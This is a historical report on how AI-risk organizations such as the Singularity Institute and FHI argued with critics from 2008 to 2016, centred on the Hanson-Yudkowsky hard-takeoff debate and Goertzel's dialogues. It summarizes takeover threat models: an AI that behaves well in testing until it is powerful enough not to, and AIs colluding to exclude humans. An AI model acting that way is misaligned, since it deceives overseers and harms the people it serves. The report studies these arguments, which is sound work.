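# How early AI risk organizations engaged hostile critics, 2008 to 2016, and what it changed

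## Who were the organizations, and who were their critics?

Between about 2008 and 2016, a few small organizations in the United States and England argued that advanced artificial intelligence could end human life. Most people who heard the argument were unconvinced, and some were hostile. AI researchers found it far-fetched, donors doubted the people making it, and bloggers mocked it. The organizations responded with public replies, debates, recorded dialogues, prizes, a closed conference and eventually research grants. In this report, a "hostile critic" is anyone who publicly rejected an organization's central claims or its competence, including the many who did so politely. An "engagement" is any deliberate act by an organization or its staff towards a critic.

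### The organizations

The oldest organization was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, was its best-known thinker throughout the period. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Michael Vassar as president from 2009 to 2012 and Luke Muehlhauser as executive director from 2011 to 2015.

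The Singularity Institute was small. In a February 2011 interview with Karnofsky (2011) for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, its staff put spending at about $500,000 a year and the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and three staff members received room and board plus $1,500 a month. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, likewise found that Thiel and a few other large donors supplied most of the revenue, and that the institute's assets would not cover a year's work.

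From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It also founded LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the arguments with critics took place. Singularity University, a separate organization, acquired the Summit in December 2012. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in the early period it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and was under strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize as academic. Its budget for 2008–09 was roughly £460,000. By late 2012 FHI had seven full-time researchers, its largest team until then, according to *Room for more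 funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, its academic manager told Beckstead (2014) that it had twelve paid staff and about £700,000 a year. Much of FHI's early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, and its focus shifted to AI around 2011.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) is a book about how machines might come to exceed human intelligence, why people might then be unable to control them, and what could be done beforehand. It began as a chapter of a planned book on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and became a bestseller.

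The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in November 2012. Tallinn gave £60,000 to start it, but it had no premises or long-term funding at the time, as its acting manager explained the next year in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. According to Beckstead's notes, its research programmes had still not begun in April 2014, and all three founders had other full-time jobs.

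The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was the last to be founded. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists five founders: Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI held its launch event at MIT in May 2014, according to its *Our history*, and volunteers ran the institute at first. Within eight months, it had organized a conference in Puerto Rico that brought critics and believers together.

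Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities whose results stand up to checking. Around 2010 it had fewer than ten staff. Karnofsky came to the subject of AI risk because GiveWell's readers kept asking whether they should give to the Singularity Institute. GiveWell did not promote the argument about AI itself. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker Karnofsky also co-founded, later grew out of GiveWell.

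The groups overlapped a good deal. Tallinn donated to the Singularity Institute, funded CSER's start and co-founded FLI, and FHI staff wrote CSER's first grant application. Praise from one of these organizations for another is therefore weak evidence that outsiders were being persuaded.

### The argument in four steps

The argument starts from the claim that it is possible to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) begins by observing that humans have a very general ability to solve problems in many domains. If brains can do this, the argument goes, there is no obvious reason why a machine never could. MIRI gave no date for AGI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction from about 2010, it said that nobody could be confident of such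 AI within the next several decades or rule out a surprise.

A hard takeoff, or "foom", is a very fast rise from roughly human to far superhuman AI, driven by the AI improving itself. The statistician I. J. Good had described such a process in 1965. The institute recognized that each improvement would make an AI better at finding more, but that the easy ones would get used up. It thought the rate of improvement would probably be high, partly because software looked like the bottleneck. By the time someone wrote the missing program, there might be a large surplus of hardware on which to run many fast copies. The first AI with human-like research ability could then become superintelligent before researchers or governments had safety measures ready.

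Most of the goals such a machine might have are bad for people. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) bases this on two claims. The first is that very capable agents can have almost any goal, so intelligence does not bring kindness; the stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The second is that nearly every goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, including what people need to live. Such a machine could harm people without malice. It might also behave well until it was powerful enough to stop doing so, which would make good behaviour in testing poor evidence of safety.

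The last step in the argument is that giving the machine a good goal is hard. On MIRI's account, human values are complex, so no short list captures them. They are also fragile, so a list with one thing missing may lose nearly everything, just as dialling nine of ten digits correctly does not reach someone ninety per cent similar to the person one wanted. An AI with the goal of making people happy might simply stimulate the pleasure centres in their brains. The problem of making an AI pursue what people value later became known as the value alignment problem. MIRI called an AI whose goals are reliably good for people "Friendly AI", a term that goes back to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001).

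The institute concluded from these premises that foundational research had to start early and that a careful Friendly AI project had to finish before less careful ones. This conclusion was at least as controversial as the premises.

Much of the urgency depends on the hard takeoff, because if the rise takes decades, people have time to notice a badly chosen goal and correct it. A critic could therefore grant that AGI is possible, that a random goal would be disastrous and that values are hard to write down, and still think the conclusion wrong. Critics also had trouble knowing exactly what they were rejecting. Goertzel (2010) complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had never seen a clear logical argument for the institute's position and had to construct one himself. The complaint is a bit harsh, since Yudkowsky had published a long book chapter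 on the subject in 2008, but the compact list of theses did not appear until May 2013.

### The critics

Five kinds of people objected, mostly to different things.

AI risk organizations told people who were trying to build AGI that their success would probably kill everyone. Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that the Singularity Institute had helped to fund in 2008, and for a while he held the title of the institute's Director of Research. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but denied that anyone had shown this to be likely. He thought it reasonably plausible that a randomly chosen mind would be unfriendly, but he doubted that human values are fragile, and he expected the approach to a hard takeoff to be fairly gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe in advance, since any system that ran on realistic computing power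 would be partly unpredictable. He proposed instead to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics by experiment, and then decide whether to go on.

Mainstream AI researchers worked on narrower problems, and the whole subject tended to seem remote to them. When Huw Price wrote about the dangers of a "singularity" in the New York Times in January 2013, Dechter (2013), who had been toiling for many months on an AI algorithm, replied in *Is AI scary?* that he was "not remotely worried". His objection rested more on experience than on any premise, and the institute had met it before. In a section of its introduction headed "Is Concern Premature?", the institute answers that researchers' overconfidence in 1956 does not show that AI will never succeed.

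Philanthropists had to decide whether to fund the work, and Karnofsky's doubts were largely about the people doing it. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI risk, but said he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. In the 2011 interview, he told its staff that he accepted many of their controversial premises but was far from convinced by the team or the approach. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders would find impressive. He also rejected the argument that a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation despite these doubts. He called this "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger describes an enormous payoff and its size is supposed to settle the matter even though nobody can estimate the odds. The institute's staff said they agreed with him on this point.

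Karnofsky (2012), in a long critique published that May as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, added an objection to the argument itself, based on the distinction between tool AI and agent AI. A tool AI only computes and displays answers, while an agent AI acts to reach goals. His example of a tool, in the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but doesn't seek to maximize anything.

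Economists and public intellectuals argued from outside the field. Robin Hanson, an economist and an FHI research associate, debated Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008, in posts they later published as a book. Hanson mainly objected to the hard takeoff. He argued that growth usually comes from many innovations spread over a whole economy, so a single project is unlikely to outrun the rest of the world. Economists did not necessarily dispute the claims about goals. Caplan, answering a list of Yudkowsky's premises point by point, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Public intellectuals more often objected that people worried about AI were reading human drives, such as a lust for power, into machines. The institute had also dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction, so the two sides were sometimes discussing different claims.

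Online opponents are harder to summarize because they mixed objections to the argument with complaints that the people around LessWrong were too certain and too deferential to Yudkowsky. Alexander Kruel, who posted there as XiXiDu, wanted someone to refute his doubts or point him to documents that would. He wrote that he did not see this happening and that he would keep saying he was unconvinced until it did.

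### What counts as a change

An exchange with a critic can have several effects, and they need not go together. Four tests keep them apart.

Comparing a critic's own words before and after contact shows whether the critic's stated view changed. Views of the danger and of the organization need separate entries, since Karnofsky in 2010 took the danger seriously but thought the institute was a poor place to donate. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether his position had changed, he replied that he still endorsed every point of his 2010 post. By this test, a year and a half of contact, including the interview, had changed neither view.

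*Did the written argument change?* A change counts only if a later text adds, drops or repairs something in a way that can be traced to the critic. A later date alone is not enough. MIRI's list of theses came two and a half years after Goertzel asked for a clear argument, and it looks like the kind of thing he wanted, but it cites Bostrom, the philosopher David Chalmers and the institute's own circle, and never Goertzel.

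*Did the organization's conduct change?* Conduct covers hiring, spending, programmes and public manner, and the stated reasons for a change matter here too. MIRI (2013) explained that the Singularity Institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University. It had chosen a bland name because researchers said they could feel awkward working under one that sounded narrow or "partisan". Outsiders' opinions clearly influenced that choice, though nobody had won an argument.

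An engagement backfired if it left the critic more opposed or gave the criticism a wider audience, even if the argument improved. The organization itself must have done something, and it is not always clear whether it did. Goertzel wrote his 2010 post because people influenced by the institute had filled the comments on his blog. One told him that going ahead without certainty of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought that commenter was probably not directly affiliated with the institute. If so, the comment was not an engagement by the institute and the post doesn't count as a backfire, although it was a long public rebuttal to the institute.

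For each of these tests, the date of the evidence matters. A statement made at the time shows what someone was willing to say before anyone knew how things would turn out. Karnofsky's 2011 notes are unusually good in this respect, because the institute's staff corrected them and their comments are still in the margins. But people who write for publication have an audience in mind, so a fundraiser may sound more confident than he is, and a critic who hopes to keep the conversation going may sound milder than he is.

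Accounts written years later can describe motives and private conversations that nobody recorded at the time, and sometimes they are the only source for why a person changed position. But the people writing them know how events turned out and often have some stake in how those events look. Sandberg warned that his history of FHI would be neither unbiased nor complete. Knowing the outcome could also distort an account of Bostrom's views. In 2010 Goertzel named him among the knowledgeable people who did not accept the Singularity Institute's conclusion. By 2014 Bostrom had written the best-known book on the danger, and anyone looking back could easily assume that he had agreed with the institute all along. Goertzel may have misread him, but something Bostrom himself wrote in 2010 would be better evidence on that question than a recollection from 2024.

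## Did public debates change the debaters' minds?

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had the longest public argument over the hard takeoff, and neither changed his conclusion. After a first exchange in June 2008, they argued from 12 November to the middle of December on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and James Miller. They debated the question again live in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, the debate transcript and some later material in more than 700 pages.

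Hanson was an unusual critic because he agreed with Yudkowsky on so much. On 18 November 2008 he listed the points he thought they shared: machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and some people should be working on how to make it friendly. He also expected rapid change. Based on the history of economic growth, he predicted another jump, after which the world economy might take only a week to a month to double. But he doubted that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of that below 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

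### What each side argued

Hanson opened with a parable about a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another and plans to keep them to itself until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. He compared it to the project of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart never claimed he would take over the world, but Hanson thought his project came as close to UberTool as anything had. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community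 of builders and users.

Hanson also pointed to the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. Each had sped up growth enormously, and the gains had spread more equally each time. Humans displaced their rivals. Farming spread about half through farmers taking land and half through neighbours copying them. The Industrial Revolution gave Edinburgh some advantage and Northern Europe a large one, but the pioneers still needed a wider economy to trade with, and others could copy them. He attributed the trend mainly to information leaking more easily.

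Yudkowsky thought economic history was the wrong place to look. He described both evolution and human thought as "optimization", a search through a huge space of possible designs for the few that work. On this view, the process doing the searching is what matters, and so far hardly anything has been able to redesign it. Cats, for example, are a product of evolution but do not improve it, and people invented writing and science with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be different, because each improvement would improve the process that makes the improvements. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where the reaction dies out if each fission sets off, on average, less than one further fission, and keeps itself going at one or more.

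He also offered a toy equation, for a civilization of people who have uploaded their minds onto computers. It is easiest to follow if y stands for the logarithm of computer speed. With human engineers, speed grows exponentially, so y rises at a steady rate. If the engineers themselves run on the computers, they think eʸ times as fast, and so

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t),

where C is a constant. As t approaches C, a date only a finite time away, y goes to infinity. Yudkowsky did not expect a real civilization to get there. He thought it would follow the curve for as long as the ordinary exponential would otherwise have lasted.

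Hanson was unpersuaded. He wrote that the mathematics can suggest runaway growth if you model any two things that speed each other up and leave out everything else, including diminishing returns. In practice, dozens of factors speed each other up, and the result is usually still only exponential growth. Another problem is that the equation describes a whole civilization, so it supports very fast growth much better than it supports one project outpacing the rest.

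By 7 December Hanson had narrowed the dispute to that last point, which he called locality. He argued that if AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, meaning many small modular pieces of knowledge, and developers share standards and content, the AI industry might grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead. For one project to do so, it would need a dense series of insights into architecture, the basic design of a mind, each powerful enough to help find the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by a million, but Hanson thought this was not nearly enough. In AI research, he had seen the same few architectural ideas keep recurring.

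Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is mostly architecture. A chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees together do not match one person's intelligence. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and he saw no reason to think that evolution had done better with the brain's software than with its hardware. Hanson accepted that there was room for improvement but said he could not infer from this how quickly anyone would find the improvements, just as a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build cars.

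### Where they talked past each other

Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly arguing over numbers that measured different things. Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky's AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He had in mind some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson turned out to be counting something like economic output, starting below one person's and ending above the whole world's. Yudkowsky seems to have been counting improvement in the AI itself.

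Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the word "week." Yudkowsky replied that a week only sounds short to a human, since an ordinary processor can do about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in that time. Hanson compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how big the universe is. His point was fair, because the number of operations is little help in judging whether a week is enough unless one knows how many the job takes.

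Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about what to count as evidence. Hanson wanted to use concepts that scholars had already tried on other problems, which for growth meant concepts from economics, and he complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had invented. Yudkowsky replied that past trends depended on engineers who think at human speed, so nobody should extrapolate them past the point where the engineers change. He also objected that Hanson's models were full of black boxes that resembled people but cost less, and that Hanson never looked inside them. Both complaints seem right. People can easily fit concepts they invent to conclusions they already hold, and a model that leaves out faster or better minds is little use for predicting what such minds would do.

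Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about politics. Hanson warned that most people who thought a plan for a world-dominating AI could succeed would see it as an act of war, however kind its makers said the AI would be. Yudkowsky protested that he had repeatedly said the AI's values should come from what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection, not from its programmers. Hanson still thought many people would resent the plan. When Yudkowsky asked what he would do with unlimited power, Hanson said he would think very carefully and take advice. He approved of Yudkowsky's work on the question, and objected only to so many people overestimating the scenario that other dangers got too little attention.

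### What each conceded

Both men knew Robert Aumann's theorem that two ideally rational people cannot keep disagreeing once their disagreement is common knowledge, meaning that each knows about it, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Yudkowsky later called their failure to converge "really quite embarrassing". They did converge a little, mostly on side issues.

Hanson listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others, such as unequal resources, a few crucial design choices, or a lack of leaks and shared standards. After Hanson reworded a sentence that misused the word "friendly", Yudkowsky accepted every item and suggested several more, many of which Hanson added. One of Yudkowsky's suggestions was "recursivity", roughly the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design. Hanson was not sure he understood it. This exchange took place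 on 16 November, at the very start of the debate, and the remaining month was largely about recursivity.

On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that his argument did not require a takeoff in one week and would also work with one that took two years, though this may always have been his view. The longer timescale matters because, as Hanson pointed out, if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was not unheard of. Hanson gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that his series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before, so he was not relying on it heavily.

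Yudkowsky also argued that even if no single AI pulled ahead of the others, AIs as a group might pull ahead of people. Slow and defenceless humans would then have little to offer, and the AIs could agree to exclude them from the system. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not put those at risk by exterminating anyone. Whether AIs would collectively turn on humans is a separate question from whether there will be a hard takeoff, so a critic who wins the argument about takeoff still has to answer it.

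### The live debate of 2011

Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, hosted the rematch in private, almost certainly on Wednesday 29 June 2011. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* gives the date as Wednesday 30 June, but that day was a Thursday, and Hanson also wrote on Sunday 3 July that the debate was on a Wednesday. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. Hanson argued against it.

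Yudkowsky and Hanson both stated their views more plainly in front of an audience. Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team whose AI becomes able to reprogram itself. He guessed that the field needed about ten more insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality, or at least more than one, fewer than a thousand and probably fewer than a hundred. Hanson said a mind was like New York City, which is good because of thousands of little things, and predicted that a better-designed city in the desert would not lure people away. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. These two comparisons are probably the clearest statement of their disagreement in the 700 pages.

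Yudkowsky also partly conceded one point. Shulman had argued that whoever could run emulated human brains 10 per cent faster than anyone else would soon control the whole market for them. Hanson answered that being 10 per cent better at one thing is rarely a huge advantage. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true "in real life", but said this was only because markets are inefficient.

The moderator counted votes before and after the debate, calling it a "highly unscientific tally". Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 to 32 and Hanson's from 40 to 33. Hanson won by one vote, or by six measured by the change in margin, but the larger effect was that twenty fewer people took either side at the end. Hanson told the room that it should be undecided. He wrote afterwards that the result was probably weak evidence about him, since contrarians usually win such debates, and he had gained on the economist Bryan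 Caplan in much the same way in an earlier one, moving from 10 votes against 42 to 20 against 25. The count measured a shift towards doubt about both sides, but it covers only one audience and cannot show whether the doubt lasted.

Live debates have a poor reputation, even among people who ask for them. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to one, agreed with him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that they are confrontational and bad for truth-seeking. The Jane Street debate was friendly, and the two speakers had already argued in writing for years, so it may have been a better debate than most.

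### The book and the later verdicts

Hanson's post of 3 July went through six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful new architectures. One was that humans completely dominate chimpanzees. Hanson replied that humans had gained culture, which brings small benefits until there is enough of it and then very large ones, so no great leap in brain design is needed to explain the result. He also argued against Yudkowsky using one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, Doug Lenat's program Eurisko. Yudkowsky admired its architecture, but Lenat had concluded from it that the main obstacle was content. Hanson admitted that Lenat's next system, Cyc, had a great deal of content and still did not learn fast.

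After more than four years, Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed about what Hanson's view was. In June 2012 Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had "one true analogy", to the farming and industrial revolutions, and that he had never been able to talk him out of it. Hanson replied in February 2013 that this was not his position. He considered the earlier jumps a useful but weak guide, and fully granted that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be a new factor in growth. But he argued that dozens of factors had come and gone over a few million years, and growth had sped up sharply and stayed fast only three times.

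Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 with "I Still Don't Get Foom", as LessWrong Wiki notes. In March 2023, with ChatGPT in the news, he still argued that a sudden escape by one self-improving system would require too many unlikely things to happen at once. Yudkowsky has since said that AI based on deep learning scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He admits he was wrong, but thinks his mistake was not being extreme enough. In September 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) marked the first anniversary of the book of that name, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

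Yudkowsky's written argument did change, and some of the change traces back to Hanson. At a conference in Oxford before the main exchange, Hanson had suggested using production functions, which economists use to relate inputs to output, and checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates. Yudkowsky wrote that it had never occurred to him that his view ought to make quantitative predictions. In 2013 he wrote a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which the debate book reprints. He had adopted Hanson's economic vocabulary, as the title shows, but he used it to defend the same conclusion.

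The institute, by then renamed MIRI, published the book with Hanson's name first on the cover. To make the exchange easier to use, Muehlhauser had asked Kaj Sotala in spring 2012 to write a summary and analysis, which became a chapter. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky had called Hanson the strongest critic of a local intelligence explosion "by around an order of magnitude", so in his view the institute was distributing the best case against its own position.

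At least one reader came away more sceptical than either author. Caplan, who announced the free e-book in September 2013 on Econlib (2013), agreed with Hanson that if superintelligence came it would come gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reported in November that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across in San Francisco or on technology blogs still centred on the question of an intelligence explosion, though he had come to doubt that it was the right thing to discuss.

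### Interviews, conferences and a bet

The science writer John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky on video for Bloggingheads.tv in 2008. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a later written interview for Scientific American, Horgan admits that it "didn't go well". He had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who predicts when superhuman intelligence will arrive by extending trends in computing, but Yudkowsky's views were nearly the opposite. In the written interview, Yudkowsky says that nobody can time AI with Moore's law, that the first superhuman intelligence is unlikely to come from humans merging with machines, and that it is false to tell people they are on course for wonderful times.

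The second attempt went better, partly because Horgan asked Yudkowsky how he differed from Kurzweil and let him answer at length. Horgan also raised his real objection, that the Singularity is an escapist fantasy distracting people from war and climate change. Yudkowsky replied that one cannot predict facts by psychoanalysing the people who believe in them. He argued that an AI's self-improvements will either keep leading to larger ones or fizzle out, and that some people will be escapist in either case.

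Horgan changed his opinion of his opponent, whom he now called "a stubbornly original theorist" and not anyone's follower. He still rejected the claim, which he introduced as one of the preposterous things that smart people believe, like the resurrection of Jesus.

At the Singularity Summits, dissenters spoke from the same stage as believers. Speakers at the first one, at Stanford in 2006, included Kurzweil, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who doubted much of Kurzweil's forecasting, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had written a book against this kind of technology. Even Goertzel praised the Summits while attacking the institute's main thesis. But nobody has to answer a conference talk, so the Summits are better evidence that the institute tolerated dissent than that it learned from it.

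*Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 Springer collection, printed short replies by other writers after many of its chapters. Hanson's reply follows the chapter on the intelligence explosion by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute. This format lets readers see the objection right after the argument and gives the critic a fixed text to answer. But a single reply allows very little discussion. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson and Yudkowsky posted for weeks before they found out that they meant different things by an order of magnitude.

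Caplan's exchange with Yudkowsky, in March 2016, was the briefest of them all. Yudkowsky set out three premises and a conclusion, and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan rejected the premise about rapid gains in capability, much as he had in 2013, and thought that Hanson had won the foom debate. He also complained that Yudkowsky had spoken only of a "possibility", and wanted a probability with a date attached. Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter. He said that nobody has good knowledge of the timing, but that his own plans seemed to assume between 8 and 40 years. He also named a result that would count against his view, and it was easier to check than anything he had offered Hanson in 2008. He would be "pretty shocked" if an AI passed an unrestricted one-hour test of all human abilities and life was going on as usual two years later.

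In January 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether unaligned AI would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, because Yudkowsky could not collect after the world ended. If the world has not ended by the deadline, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. These terms amount to a thirteen-year loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, so someone could take his side of the bet without thinking the end of the world especially likely.

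## What came of arguing with people who were building AGI?

AGI researchers had more at stake in arguing with the Singularity Institute than Robin Hanson did in arguing with Yudkowsky. The institute thought their success would probably kill everyone, so losing the argument could mean giving up their work. Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang and Bill Hibbard all argued with the institute, and in 2012 each wrote a public dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director. Muehlhauser opened all three with much the same list of shared beliefs. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) lists six, including that AGI is likely this century, that it poses existential risks but could also be the best thing that ever happens to us, and that a good outcome will take careful effort. All three researchers accepted the list, though Wang said it depended on what "AGI" meant. By the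 end of the year Hibbard was a research associate of the institute, while Goertzel and Wang had not changed their positions.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had been closer to the institute than almost any other critic. As its Director of Research, he had directed only OpenCog, which he and the institute had jointly paid to start. The connection weakened when Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as leader. The institute decided OpenCog was outside its focus, and Goertzel later gave up the title. He seems to have held no grudge. He was still one of the institute's advisers when he wrote, in his October 2010 post, that it had been good to him. IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, also published the post.

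He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. He pieced together the argument for it from conversations and online material. Three of its four premises were familiar: a randomly chosen mind would almost certainly be unfriendly, human values are fragile, and a hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI is intelligent enough. The fourth was that such a takeoff will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

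Goertzel granted that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the premises. He found the premise about random minds the most plausible, but even there he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the rest of the universe. He thought human values were robust because they have changed a great deal over history and already take many forms. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since all that variation is among humans, who share most of their psychology. He didn't know how to estimate the odds of a hard takeoff, and he had no strong view on how one would end if it began with an AGI that seemed friendly but was not provably so.

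Goertzel had reasons besides the unpredictability of practical systems to doubt that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists keep revising. It also needs a mathematically precise goal, and nobody knows how to turn "safety" into one. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far more computing power than anyone could supply. Even so, he considered it closer to a Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public.

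He also thought that delaying AGI would lead to more deaths, since it could help to cure diseases. One commenter had compared his work to the Holocaust, and he replied with the slogan "You don't have to kill my grandma to avoid the Holocaust!" That commenter was one of many, and others had written to him privately. In 2012 he recalled some of them saying the institute had proved that OpenCog would kill everyone if it reached human level. He added that the institute's leading figures had not written these comments. Its supporters were claiming more than it had shown, and he responded by attacking the institute's own position.

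### The dialogue with Goertzel

Muehlhauser started the dialogue in January 2012 by asking how Goertzel thought people should reason, because he suspected that he and Goertzel disagreed about this more than about AI. Starting with that question was probably a mistake. Goertzel said he doubted the power of formal rationality and strongly suspected that extrasensory perception was real. He also thought that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser and many LessWrong readers did not know what this meant, and some of those readers stopped taking Goertzel seriously.

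In March they got to the Scary Idea. Goertzel said that the 2010 post still reflected his basic opinion. Michael Anissimov, who had long worked for the institute, had promised him a rigorous argument after reading it, but had not delivered one. Goertzel then described an argument with Anna Salamon, who had given a guest lecture in a class he was teaching at Rutgers University in 2010. She had told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a random mind would not be friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build one, and that AGI developers would choose goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like design, and would raise the machine among people. She then said that the risk was at least not zero, so it was better to be careful. He said he had had much the same argument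 with five other people connected with the institute, including Yudkowsky.

Goertzel was paraphrasing from memory, but he had found a real gap in the argument. Friendly minds may be rare among all possible minds, but that matters little if engineers choose from a small and unusual part of the range. An argument for near-certain disaster has to show that minds people have tried to make friendly would still usually turn out badly. The claim that values are fragile is meant to show this, and it was one of the premises Goertzel rejected.

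Muehlhauser conceded more than any other representative of the institute had. He said the Scary Idea was a common view there and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to work through the arguments and then write up those for whatever he ended up believing. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response".

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Goertzel. Muehlhauser told him that he had the same complaint and wished Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written such a paper ten years earlier. But Goertzel did win a small correction. He objected that a chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon implied he did no work on safety when it dismissed his "AI Nanny", a limited AI that would watch over humanity and hold off dangerous technologies. Muehlhauser said he had not meant that, and agreed to clarify the passage before submitting the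 final draft.

In April Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued about a paper by Bostrom, who held that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel replied that this might be true, but that only what was likely in practice mattered, and he expected intelligence and goals to be closely linked in practice, though he admitted he had no rigorous argument. Muehlhauser asked why a machine would ever decide that its own final goal was stupid and replace it, when keeping a goal is usually the best way to achieve it. Goertzel answered that describing a superhuman mind as something that optimizes was like a dog describing a person as an "eating and mating power". On 1 May Muehlhauser wrote that the discussion was reaching diminishing returns, and he let Goertzel have the last word.

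Goertzel said that he and the institute both held strong intuitions but could argue only for much weaker claims. The institute felt that AGI would almost certainly kill everyone but could show only that it plausibly might, while he felt that a well-raised OpenCog would be benevolent but could show only that it might be. He added that in a democratic society a rough intuition is enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. He was right about the politics, but that is no reason to trust his intuition over the institute's.

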